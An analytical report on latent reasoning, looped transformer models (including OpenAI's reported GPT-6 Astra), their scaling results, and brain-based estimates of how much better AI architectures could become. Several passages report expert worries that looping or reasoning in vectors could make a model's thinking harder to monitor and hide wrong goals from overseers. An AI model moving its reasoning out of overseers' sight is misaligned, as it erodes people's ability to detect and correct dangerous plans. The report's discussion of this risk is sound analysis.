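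*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model refines 64 vectors in two rounds before it writes any code. It averaged 63.6% on four tests, against 63.2% for a version that writes out its reasoning. However, a version trained to answer without reasoning scored 62.7%, so written reasoning added only half a point on these tests and was not hard to match.

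Both methods have trouble with longer reasoning. LOTUS did slightly worse when Fan and colleagues ran it for seven rounds after training it for six. In a simpler version of the programming model, the average score fell from 63.2% with three rounds to 61.2% with six. Written reasoning is valuable largely because a model can keep going when a problem is hard, and frontier models can write chains hundreds of pages long. By contrast, 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps. The 2026 results therefore show only that latent reasoning can replace short chains of thought in small models.

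### Why training becomes slower

The main drawback of feeding vectors back is that the model has to process text in order during training. A text model can learn to predict every token in a document from the tokens before it in a single pass, because the whole document is already there. If the input at position 500 includes a vector that the model produces at position 499, the model has to finish position 499 first.

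Training a 100-layer model on a 10,000-token document ordinarily takes 100 sequential steps, one per layer. If every position passed a vector to the next, training would take a million sequential steps. The total arithmetic would be about the same, but AI chips are efficient because they process thousands of positions at once, so most of their capacity would sit idle. Developers could keep the chips busier by training on more documents at a time, as far as memory allowed, but each document would still take a million steps.

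Training time depends on how many vectors the model feeds back. Coconut with n latent steps needs n + 1 passes for each training example, which is tolerable when n is six. Zhang and colleagues found that training with five latent vectors took about one hour, compared with four for written reasoning, probably because the vectors replaced much longer text. The extra passes would slow training severely in the first stage, when a model reads trillions of tokens. LOTUS avoids most of this slowdown by updating all its latent positions together, so the number of sequential passes depends on the number of rounds, not the length of the reasoning.

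With a fixed stock of chips, this inefficiency directly offsets the new design's gain. If latent training used the chips only a tenth as efficiently, the design would need a compute-equivalent gain of more than ten to come out ahead.

### The forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* suggests that this drawback probably explains why, to its authors' knowledge, no leading company had adopted latent reasoning in its best models by early 2025. In the scenario, thousands of automated researchers solve the problem in March 2027. *AI 2027* forecasts that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027 because techniques will improve and a larger share of training will happen after pretraining.

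The growth of later training is a good reason to expect a change. In reinforcement learning, a text model already writes its attempts one token at a time, so feeding vectors back would slow that part down much less. Some of the penalty would remain, because a text model can process all the tokens of a completed attempt together to work out how to adjust its parameters, whereas a model like Coconut has to work back through its vectors in order. Reinforcement learning also depends on comparing different attempts at the same problem. Text models vary their attempts by picking tokens at random, but Coconut's latent steps come out the same every time. Grau García and colleagues deal with this by having the model predict a range of possible vectors and picking one at random.

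The claim that automated researchers would find the missing techniques has less support, because the scenario assumes it rather than deriving it from evidence about what such researchers could do. Kokotajlo seems to regard any particular breakthrough as far from certain. A comment in the online discussion *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes him as giving a roughly 8% chance each year of a breakthrough, such as neuralese or learning on the job, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two.

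The timing is also uncertain. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that continued, the two years from the scenario's publication to April 2027 would become about three. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already uses a related method called recurrent depth, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*.

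Latent reasoning is not essential to the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*. Automated researchers triple the pace of algorithmic progress before they make that breakthrough. The scenario also allows that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still think in ordinary English, which would make it much easier to notice if they had the wrong goals.

### Would companies switch?

Supporters of a switch argue that reasoning in text wastes computation. Hao and colleagues point out that most tokens in a chain of thought only make the sentences read smoothly, yet each takes about as much compute as a token that settles a difficult step. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which people's language areas stayed largely inactive during reasoning. A more general argument is that a model able to use both vectors and text could do everything a text model can, and more. That is true in principle,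 but training might not find the better method, as Coconut's failure without written guidance shows.

But text has a large advantage in training data, because the internet contains a vast amount of human reasoning in words and no comparable collection of latent thoughts. LOTUS and the programming model both learned their latent steps from written ones. Learning this way makes it easier to match written reasoning than to surpass it.

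Text may also be more reliable over long chains of reasoning. Choosing a token replaces the model's state with one of 100,000 standard vectors, which wipes out small errors. When a model feeds its own vectors back, small errors can build up from step to step. This could partly explain why extra rounds made the 2026 models worse, though neither study tested it.

Readable reasoning also helps developers find out why a model failed and gives them examples for training the next one. It lets people or other AI systems watch for dangerous plans, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI has found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A company might give up these benefits for a large gain in performance, but probably not for a small one. Latent vectors can still be partly readable, though. When Fan and colleagues translated LOTUS's vectors back into tokens, the most likely token matched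 the correct one in the written solution 71% of the time, partly because they had trained the vectors to match written steps. A model free to develop its own form of reasoning might be much harder to read.

The strongest argument for switching to latent reasoning is that a growing share of training happens after pretraining, which reduces the main drawback of the switch. But no published result shows latent reasoning beating text on long, difficult problems, where the gain would have to appear, and this is the strongest argument against switching.

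### Speed, efficiency or capability?

Latent reasoning could affect a software intelligence explosion by making each AI researcher faster, by letting the same chips run more of them, or by making them better at research. The evidence is strongest for speed, but faster reasoning doesn't speed up the rest of the work. In the programming tests, the reasoning phase shrank from 2.47 seconds to 0.06, but the total time fell only from 15.2 seconds to 11.5, because writing the code took much longer than reasoning. An AI researcher would also have to wait for experiments. If waiting took up half its time, a 2.5× speed-up in reasoning would make it only about 1.4 times as fast overall.

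Models that reason in vectors may, however, be less efficient to run. The programming model used about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the version with written reasoning, and almost twice as much memory. LOTUS has a similar problem, because it makes 900 updates (six rounds over 150 positions), while the written solutions in Hao and colleagues' maths tests averaged 25 tokens. Both speed tests ran one request at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle, so the extra arithmetic adds little time. A company running millions of AI researchers would try to keep its chips fully occupied. If arithmetic were the limit, a 1.6-fold increase would cut the number of AI researchers it could run by almost 40%.

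Latent reasoning can save arithmetic if it uses fewer steps, as Coconut and CODI do. In Fan and colleagues' tests, CODI took 88 milliseconds to reason, even less than LOTUS, but it scored 60.8%, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning. So far, the methods that save arithmetic have lost accuracy as models grew, and those that keep the accuracy use more arithmetic. A method that saved arithmetic without losing accuracy would let each chip run more AI researchers, and would count as an ordinary, though one-off, efficiency gain in the growth models.

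Latent reasoning could matter most for its effect on capability, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest. The superposition result shows that vectors can make some searches much shorter, and a researcher able to weigh many possible experiments at once might choose better ones. But the only large advantage in Coconut's results came mostly from the training stages, and the 2026 methods roughly match written reasoning on the tasks they were trained for. LOTUS scored 1.8 points higher than written reasoning on average across three other sets of maths problems, mainly because of one set of simple word problems. If latent reasoning made models more capable, its advantage would grow as problems got longer and harder, and nobody has yet published such a result for models that reason mainly in vectors.

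## What have looped models gained so far?

Looped models run some of their layers several times before they choose each token. They still write their chain of thought as text, so looping changes a language model less than Coconut does. The idea dates from 2018, and in September 2026 a news report said that OpenAI had built it into GPT-6 Astra. If so, looping offers a rare chance to see what happens when a leading model uses an unusual architecture.

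### Running the same layers again

Astral Codex Ten explains looping with a model of only four layers. An ordinary model runs them once each, so its serial depth is four. A looped version might run the middle two layers three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The looped model stores only four layers but performs eight steps, so its serial depth is eight. It needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary eight-layer model of the same width. Looping saves only the memory that four more layers would take up. It doesn't shrink the store of vectors that attention keeps for earlier tokens, because each pass through a layer produces different vectors.

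Adding a new layer also adds parameters in which training can store facts and skills, while repeating a layer only reuses the parameters it already has. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving a mathematician more time with a problem, and adding new layers to hiring a mathematician with more training.

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by training three kinds of model on the same 336 billion tokens. The shallow model had 28 layers. The looped model also stored 28 layers but ran the middle 12 eight times, for a serial depth of 112. The deep model had 112 separate layers, so it used about as much compute as the looped model but stored four times as many parameters. The last column shows how much of the gap between the shallow and deep models looping closed.

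| Test | Shallow | Looped | Deep | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 29.1% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 94% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 12.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% | 57% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 49% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2% | 28.6% | 38.8% | 25% |

Looping gave nearly all the benefit of extra layers on school maths, but only a quarter of it on factual questions. It did less well on harder maths, perhaps because solving those problems also requires techniques the model must have stored. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to see how much the scores vary by chance, but the differences are large.

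### From a prototype to open models

The best-known looped language model is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. Text passes through two opening layers, then a block of four layers that can repeat many times, then two closing layers. With 32 loops the serial depth is 132 layers, and with 64 it is 260. Each loop also receives the output of the opening layers, so the model always has access to the question.

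Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so anyone running the model can choose a number, such as 8, 32 or 64, or have it stop looping once another pass barely changes the next-token prediction. Extra loops greatly improved the model's reasoning, though the benefit varied by task, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on school maths and programming kept rising with more.

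Unlike Coconut, Huginn learned to use its extra steps without specially prepared examples. But Geiping and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they trained only one model at that size. Their results also don't settle whether loops are a good use of compute, because every added loop requires more of it.

Later developers of looped models have mostly used far fewer loops. Raschka describes two examples. Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026 with downloadable parameters, has about 3 billion parameters and runs its 22 layers twice, for a serial depth of 44. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped slightly but made training slower and less stable. They also found that converting an ordinary model into a looped one worked less well than training with loops from the start. When they made both passes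 share one store of attention vectors, the store halved in size but the model got worse.

### What is one loop worth?

How much looped models have gained depends on whether a developer needs to save memory or compute. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same training data. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a broad set of tests, close to the 25.5 scored by an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. The looped model needed much less memory, but it ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so by a rough count it used about twice as much compute per token as the larger model.

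Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, held compute fixed instead. All their models performed 20 layer steps per token. The ordinary one had 20 separate layers, while the others had two opening layers, two closing layers and a block in between that ran two, four or eight times. The more often the block ran, the fewer layers it contained. After 116 training runs, they fitted a formula for the number of parameters that an ordinary model would need to do as well:

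effective parameters = N_once + n^φ × N_loop

N_once counts the parameters the model uses once per token, N_loop counts those in the repeated block, and n is the number of times the block runs. If φ (phi) were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, while at 0 the repeats would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is therefore as good as about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46) but uses as much compute as four.

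In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. A company short of compute would get better performance by training the billion-parameter model.

The value of a loop can depend on the design, though. When Schwethelm and colleagues let several parallel streams of information pass between loops, φ rose to 0.65, which makes running a block four times worth about 2.5 blocks. A common shortcut that trains only the last few loops lowered φ to 0.38, but it still improved the models' predictions because the compute it saved allowed training on more text.

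### Adding experts to make up for lost parameters

At a fixed compute budget, looped models usually store fewer parameters than the models they are compared with, so these comparisons can't show whether repetition itself is harmful. Developers can test this with mixture-of-experts models, because they can add parameters to these models, in extra sub-networks called experts, without adding much compute per token.

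*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, uses this to match looped and ordinary models on compute per token, total parameters and the memory for attention vectors. In one pair, the ordinary model had 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model ran its middle six layers twice, which would have raised compute per token, so the researchers shortened its vectors to 1,056 numbers. That removed parameters from every expert, so they increased the number of experts to 288 to restore the total.

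With everything matched, the looped model reached the same loss as the non-looped one with 7–10% less training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 15–18% less at 10²¹, which are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.1× and 1.2×. It also scored higher in 83 of 96 comparisons on a broad set of tests, with the largest advantage on code. Two passes did better than three or four, because the researchers had to make the model narrower for each extra pass.

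Experts may also make the repeated passes more useful, since a token can be routed to different experts on each pass. Huang and colleagues tested this by forcing every later pass to reuse the experts chosen on the first, and accuracy fell on all six tests. In their comparison of mixture-of-experts models at equal compute, a looped model with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 32 billion on GSM8K, by 83.6% to 80.8%, and tied on MATH500. It lost by 8 points on TriviaQA, and the ordinary model led on seven of the ten tests. The looped model had a quarter of the ordinary model's parameters, whereas *SMELT* gives both models the same number, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

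| Study | What the models had in common | Largest scale tested | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie and colleagues | Parameters and data | 1.3 billion parameters | Nearly matches an ordinary model 1.7 times the size, for more compute |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Compute and serial depth | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Compute, serial depth and data | About 10²² FLOP | Behind on seven of ten tests, ahead on two |
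| *SMELT* | Compute, parameters, data and attention memory | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7–18% less training compute |

### Does the gain grow with compute?

*SMELT* gives the best evidence that the advantage of looping grows with scale. As compute grew, the removable part of the loss fell slightly faster for the looped models, with an exponent of 0.250 against 0.237. If that pattern holds, looping is a scale-dependent gain, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM but much smaller. Extrapolated to 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves give a compute saving of 20–24%, but for two of the three sets of models the 95% interval runs from no saving to about half.

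The compute-equivalent gain from looping grew by about 10% when training compute rose from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. If it kept growing by 10% with each further tenfold increase in compute, it would reach about 2× in a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate is probably too high, because the paper's curves already flatten by 10²² FLOP.

Schwethelm and colleagues found no such growth. Their looped models trailed ordinary ones by a similar amount across a roughly fiftyfold range in compute. When they trained a much larger pair as a check, the model with four loops still trailed by about as much. Their models had no experts, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they show that looping doesn't always produce a growing advantage.

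Prairie and colleagues found that looping helps more as compute increases, but only for a model of fixed size. With 140 million parameters, the looped model scored slightly lower than the ordinary one at 10¹⁸ FLOP (7.6 against 7.9) and higher at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ (16.2 against 15.0). A small model learns less and less from extra text, so at some point it is better to use extra compute on loops. In their fits, the best use of ten times as much compute is about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. A company that can afford a bigger model could use the extra compute for that instead.

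More loops don't help without limit, either. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, fitted several formulas to models with up to eight loops and then predicted the results for sixteen. Among models without experts, the most accurate was one in which loops can add only a finite number of effective parameters:

effective parameters = N + a × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(n−1)/b))

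Here N is the model's own parameter count, a sets the ceiling, and b sets how many loops it takes to approach that ceiling. The formula's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula like the one Schwethelm and colleagues use, in which each extra loop keeps adding parameters. Chen and colleagues found that models with more experts have a higher ceiling and take more loops to approach it.

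They also trained a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for each. With five loops, the smaller model roughly matched the larger one on two reasoning tests, but across all fourteen tests it averaged 46.9 to the larger model's 50.2. It was trained on only half as much text, because the loops used up the rest of its compute, and it needed 1.8 times as much compute to run. By their formula, loops are the better choice when memory is tight, and more experts are better when it isn't. A company with large data centres usually isn't short of memory, although *SMELT* suggests that it can gain from combining the two.

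### GPT-6 Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* was the first to report the technique, on 1 September 2026, a few days before OpenAI released the model. It reported that the technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Writing shortly after the release, Raschka considered it highly likely that Astra used loops, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

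OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 as an illustration. At that figure, Astra could perform up to 240 steps per token, fewer than Huginn performs with 64 loops. Raschka points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model that simply had more ordinary layers.

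People who see this as a small step can point out that developers have been making models deeper for years, from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3. If Astra takes perhaps 180 steps, it continues that trend with fewer resources, and it still has to write down its intermediate results as often as an ordinary model of the same depth.

Critics worry more about future models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to follow than earlier models'. He warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the looping, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026). His colleague Ryan Greenblatt fears that a scaled-up version could move nearly all of a model's reasoning out of the text, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*. The same article reports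 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

The research so far gives companies little reason to go from a few loops to hundreds. Two passes worked best for both *SMELT* and Nanbeige, and each further loop uses compute that could go to a larger model or a longer chain of thought. Developers also can't just add loops after training. Prairie and colleagues found that extra loops stop helping at about the number a model trained with. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, added loops to an existing half-billion-parameter model, which kept working on an artificial task only up to about 1.5 times its training depth.

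Companies may also limit looping because they want the written reasoning to stay informative, a goal Pachocki calls core to OpenAI's research. But the largest of these studies used thousands of times less compute than a frontier model, and most measured how well models predict text, not how well they solve long problems. A better method of training deep loops could make looping more worthwhile, so the critics' worry is reasonable, though the published results don't yet support it.

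### Did progress jump?

On most measures, Astra does not look like a jump in capability. Raschka found it better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in practically every category. But Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs its own tests, placed Astra among the leading models but not far ahead of the others on both its Intelligence Index and its index for coding agents.

The exception is ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, on which Astra scored 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Loops might help most on this kind of test, since the controlled studies found that looping improved multi-step reasoning the most and factual recall the least. But none of those studies found a gain nearly this large from looping at equal compute, so something else about Astra probably accounts for most of the difference.

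Several things other than loops could explain Astra's performance. Raschka credits mainly better training methods and data, and thinks The Information's report overestimated how much loops contributed. OpenAI reportedly bought tens of thousands of Mac computers so that its models could practise using ordinary software, and Astra improved especially in operating programs and in graphics. Astra also needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach a given accuracy, which would make sense if loops had replaced some of its written reasoning. But stronger models often use fewer tokens anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody has suggested that loops explain the difference.

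The independent indexes are a fairly weak test of what looping contributed, because they compare Astra with rivals whose designs are also secret. If Anthropic or Google already used loops, a gain from looping would not show up as a lead for OpenAI. Comparing Astra with a version trained without loops, on the same data and with the same compute, would give a much clearer answer.

The scaling laws suggest that the gain would be hard to distinguish from the other differences between one model and the next. If software efficiency triples each year, a gain of 1.2× equals about two months of progress, and the optimistic 2× equals less than eight. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, 2× equals less than four months. With a fixed stock of chips, the gain would also be largely a one-off.

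The Astra case is good evidence that an architecture many people considered speculative can be used in a leading model without an obvious break in the overall trend. According to Astral Codex Ten, some critics of *AI 2027* said it misled readers with a hypothetical technology. OpenAI reportedly adopted a more limited technique related to the scenario's latent reasoning, so the case is little evidence of what the full version would do.

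Progress toward Astra was also gradual. In the eight years between the first looped transformer and the report about OpenAI, researchers learned to loop only the middle layers, keep training stable and add experts to replace lost parameters. Each step was useful on its own and took ordinary research. Automated researchers could plausibly make many such improvements, but they would need a great many if each gave a gain of only 1.2× or even 2×.

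## How much better could an undiscovered architecture be?

The new designs researchers have measured so far, such as looping, bring modest gains. The human brain is some evidence that much larger gains are possible. People learn to speak, reason and do research from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs, and perhaps with much less computation. If a computer can learn the way the brain does, then designs far better than the transformer exist, though researchers may not find them soon.

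### How much less data people need

Children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while developers often train language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). That is 10,000 to a million times as many. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a 13-year-old has received 100 million to 1 billion words, and large models are still trained on at least a thousand times as many.

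Children's learning also speeds up. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how children's and language models' vocabularies grow as they take in more language. Children got better at learning words from what they heard, but language models did not, even when they trained on speech addressed to children, so the choice of words alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

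*Baby Scale* lists architecture, training and the data itself as likely causes of the gap. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, provides some evidence for the first two. According to *Once Upon a Time*, the contest's most promising improvements came from changes to the architecture and the training objective.

But developers have also had little reason to save data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) points out that standard training recipes are designed for an unlimited supply of text, and that most models are trained on each passage only once. When only 100 million different tokens were available, choosing better training settings and combining the predictions of several models lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with an earlier recipe for scarce data. *Pre-training under infinite compute*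 (2025) also studies how to compress such a group of models into one. Much of this work saves data by using more compute, so it doesn't help a company that is short of chips.

### How much computation a lifetime takes

The usual starting point is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). His main method is to count signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between cells), and he estimates that each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

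A second method estimates the retina's computation and scales it up to the whole brain. If the retina only detects edges and motion, this gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second. If matching the retina takes as much computation as the neural networks that predict its output, the estimate rises to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is probably enough for everything the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

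Multiplying these figures by the number of seconds in thirty years, about 10⁹, gives the lifetime totals below. The third column compares them with the largest training runs of 2025, and the last compares them with the 10²⁸ FLOP that Forethought assumes for training the first AI able to do all AI research.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP over 30 years | Compared with 10²⁶ | Compared with 10²⁸ |
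|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000× less | 1,000,000× less |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100× less | 10,000× less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | The same | 100× less |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 10,000× more | 100× more |

Forethought uses the second row, in which human learning is 10,000 times more efficient than the AI's training. It gives a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times, which matches the first three rows. Forethought calls this a "very toy calculation", and the 10²⁸ FLOP for fully automating AI research is a guess. If 10²⁷ FLOP is enough, the gap is ten times smaller.

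The comparison also understates how much the models learn, because a human lifetime produces an expert in one or two fields, while a language model learns something about nearly all of them. But Carlsmith's figures estimate how much computation is enough, and the minimum may be far lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that the number is sufficient but not how few would do.

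Earlier guesses about the gap had an even weaker basis. In her 2020 Bio Anchors forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the algorithms of the time were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* objected that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

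### What else could explain the gap?

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain doesn't start from nothing. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* examines an estimate that all the animal nervous systems along the way performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵. If this computation counts toward the total, producing the brain took vastly more computation than producing any AI model.

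However, evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, which Forethought puts at no more than about 10⁹ bits. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 16,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain much knowledge of the world, though it has room for a good learning method and some useful instincts. Evolution's search is better evidence that such a method is hard to find than that using it would take a lot of compute.

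The brain's size may explain some of its data efficiency. Larger networks generally need fewer examples to reach a given performance, and the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses are a hundred times as many as the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. But in the scaling law for language models, size can't make up for all the missing data. The law's exponent for data is about 0.37, so cutting the data 10,000-fold multiplies the data-dependent part of the loss by about 30, however large the network is. If the brain followed the same law, it could not learn as well as it does from so few words.

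People also learn from their senses. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If, for illustration, every fibre carried one bit a second, a three-year-old would have taken in about 10¹³ bytes through both eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. This weakens the comparison based on word counts, but sight can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind also learn to talk and reason.

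So evolution, size and the senses probably account for part of the gap, but nobody knows how much of it is left for a better learning method to explain.

### How far software could go beyond the brain

Forethought argues that human learning is itself far from the limit. It lists seven possible improvements and guesses how much each could add.

| Improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
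|---|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10× | 100,000× |
| Studying only relevant material | 3× | 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× | 300× |
| No biological limits on wiring and signals | 3× | 100× |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3× | 10× |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3× | 30× |
| Faster communication between copies | 3× | 10× |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000×, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high guesses gives about 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought lowers to 10 because the total seems extreme and some gains may be counted twice. Forethought then adds the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning, and uses the resulting range of 6 to 16 in its simulations.

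Only the first row is based on much calculation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a second of experience as one piece of data, the brain has 10¹⁴ parameters but only 10⁹ pieces of data. By this rule, a much smaller network trained on far more data could do equally well with about 30,000 times less compute. Forethought acknowledges that a brain may follow a completely different rule. Counting a second of experience as one piece of data is also arbitrary. Counting it as a hundred pieces would reduce both the brain's apparent shortage of data and the estimated gain.

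The first three rows concern data and together range from 90× to 300 million×. The other four are closer to architecture and range from 81× to 300,000×. At the high end, then, most of the room for improvement comes from better data, and an AI company could pursue some of that improvement without a new architecture.

Multiplying the guesses also assumes that the gains don't overlap, but past improvements did overlap when researchers combined them. Forethought adds that improvements of this size would be far larger than any on record, since the largest measured gain it cites is a hundredfold over three years. Its lower figure of six orders of magnitude seems easier to defend than sixteen, but even six includes at least two for catching up with the brain, which nobody yet knows how to do.

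### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes draws a much more dramatic conclusion from the brain, inferring that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He argues that human intelligence comes mainly from one learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit into a small genome. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

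Byrnes expects a design with this core to need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training. He thinks that once it could do impressive things language models can't, superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes therefore expects the whole transition to take two years at most, and thinks it could happen within a single training run.

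This takeoff would be faster than most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, but it would not count as one because it would not depend on AI improving AI. Byrnes thinks that by the time such a system could do excellent AI research, it would already be close to superhuman at everything else, so its research would only shorten an already short takeoff.

### Is the core simple, and would it be cheap?

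Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes in the online discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* that a simple core doesn't mean a short development. He argued that a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, yet they took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model. Another commenter suggested that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a predictive model of the world, and that the parts that language models lack lie in other regions of the brain. If so, developers could add those parts to a language model instead of replacing it.

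Nobody understands the cortex well enough to settle this. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories about it contradict one another, and that simulations based on them have no practical use. The brain shows that a better learning method exists, but not that the method is simple enough for a small team to write down.

Byrnes's claim about compute goes further than the brain estimates support. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second falls within Carlsmith's main range, though below his central figure. But Byrnes also expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than the language models of 2022 did. The largest of those took roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so he expects 10²¹ to 10²², which is at or below the bottom of the main range for a human lifetime. A good artificial design might be that much more efficient than the brain, but Byrnes bases the figure largely on his own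 views about which computations the brain performs.

### Would the last stretch be short?

Byrnes compares the design he expects to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but becoming far better than any human then took little extra work. Greenblatt answers that the step from skilled to superhuman play probably took 30 to 300 times as much compute, and that Go programs in general took many years to pass through the range of human skill.

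Greenblatt expects the first working version of a brain-like design to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. Developers would run it on the largest available clusters and combine it with language models. He thinks someone would use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He forecasts a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

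Byrnes doesn't dispute that early versions would work badly, but he argues that they would also do nothing language models can't, so nobody would take much notice until the design was nearly complete. He also doesn't expect adding imitation of human text to help. A language model learns to repeat a puzzling remark where a person would ask what it means, and he thinks this habit would get in the way of understanding.

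In the same discussion, one commenter pointed out that evolution proceeds by small changes, so the brain must contain many innovations that were useful separately. Another replied that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually. The steam engine example shows that Byrnes's scenario is possible. But AI developers choose which pieces to build first, and they have strong reasons to choose ones that are immediately useful.

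Byrnes also uses the history of language models to support his forecast of a sudden takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that researchers quickly get close to the best an approach can do with the available data and hardware, because small changes to the learning algorithm have added little since the transformer. A new approach should then mature quickly too. However, language models still needed years of growth in data and compute after 2017 before they became widely useful. Byrnes answers that his design would rely on neither, so his forecast depends heavily on the claim that training would take little compute. If training took 10²⁶ FLOP, each attempt would be expensive, few organisations could make one, and Greenblatt's slower path would be more likely.

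### The record of would-be replacements

A common objection to Byrnes is that someone would already have found a far better design if one existed. He replies that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. That fits his point that an answer can exist for generations before anyone finds it, but AI's role in the proof is in tension with his view that language models will remain research aids comparable to a search engine.

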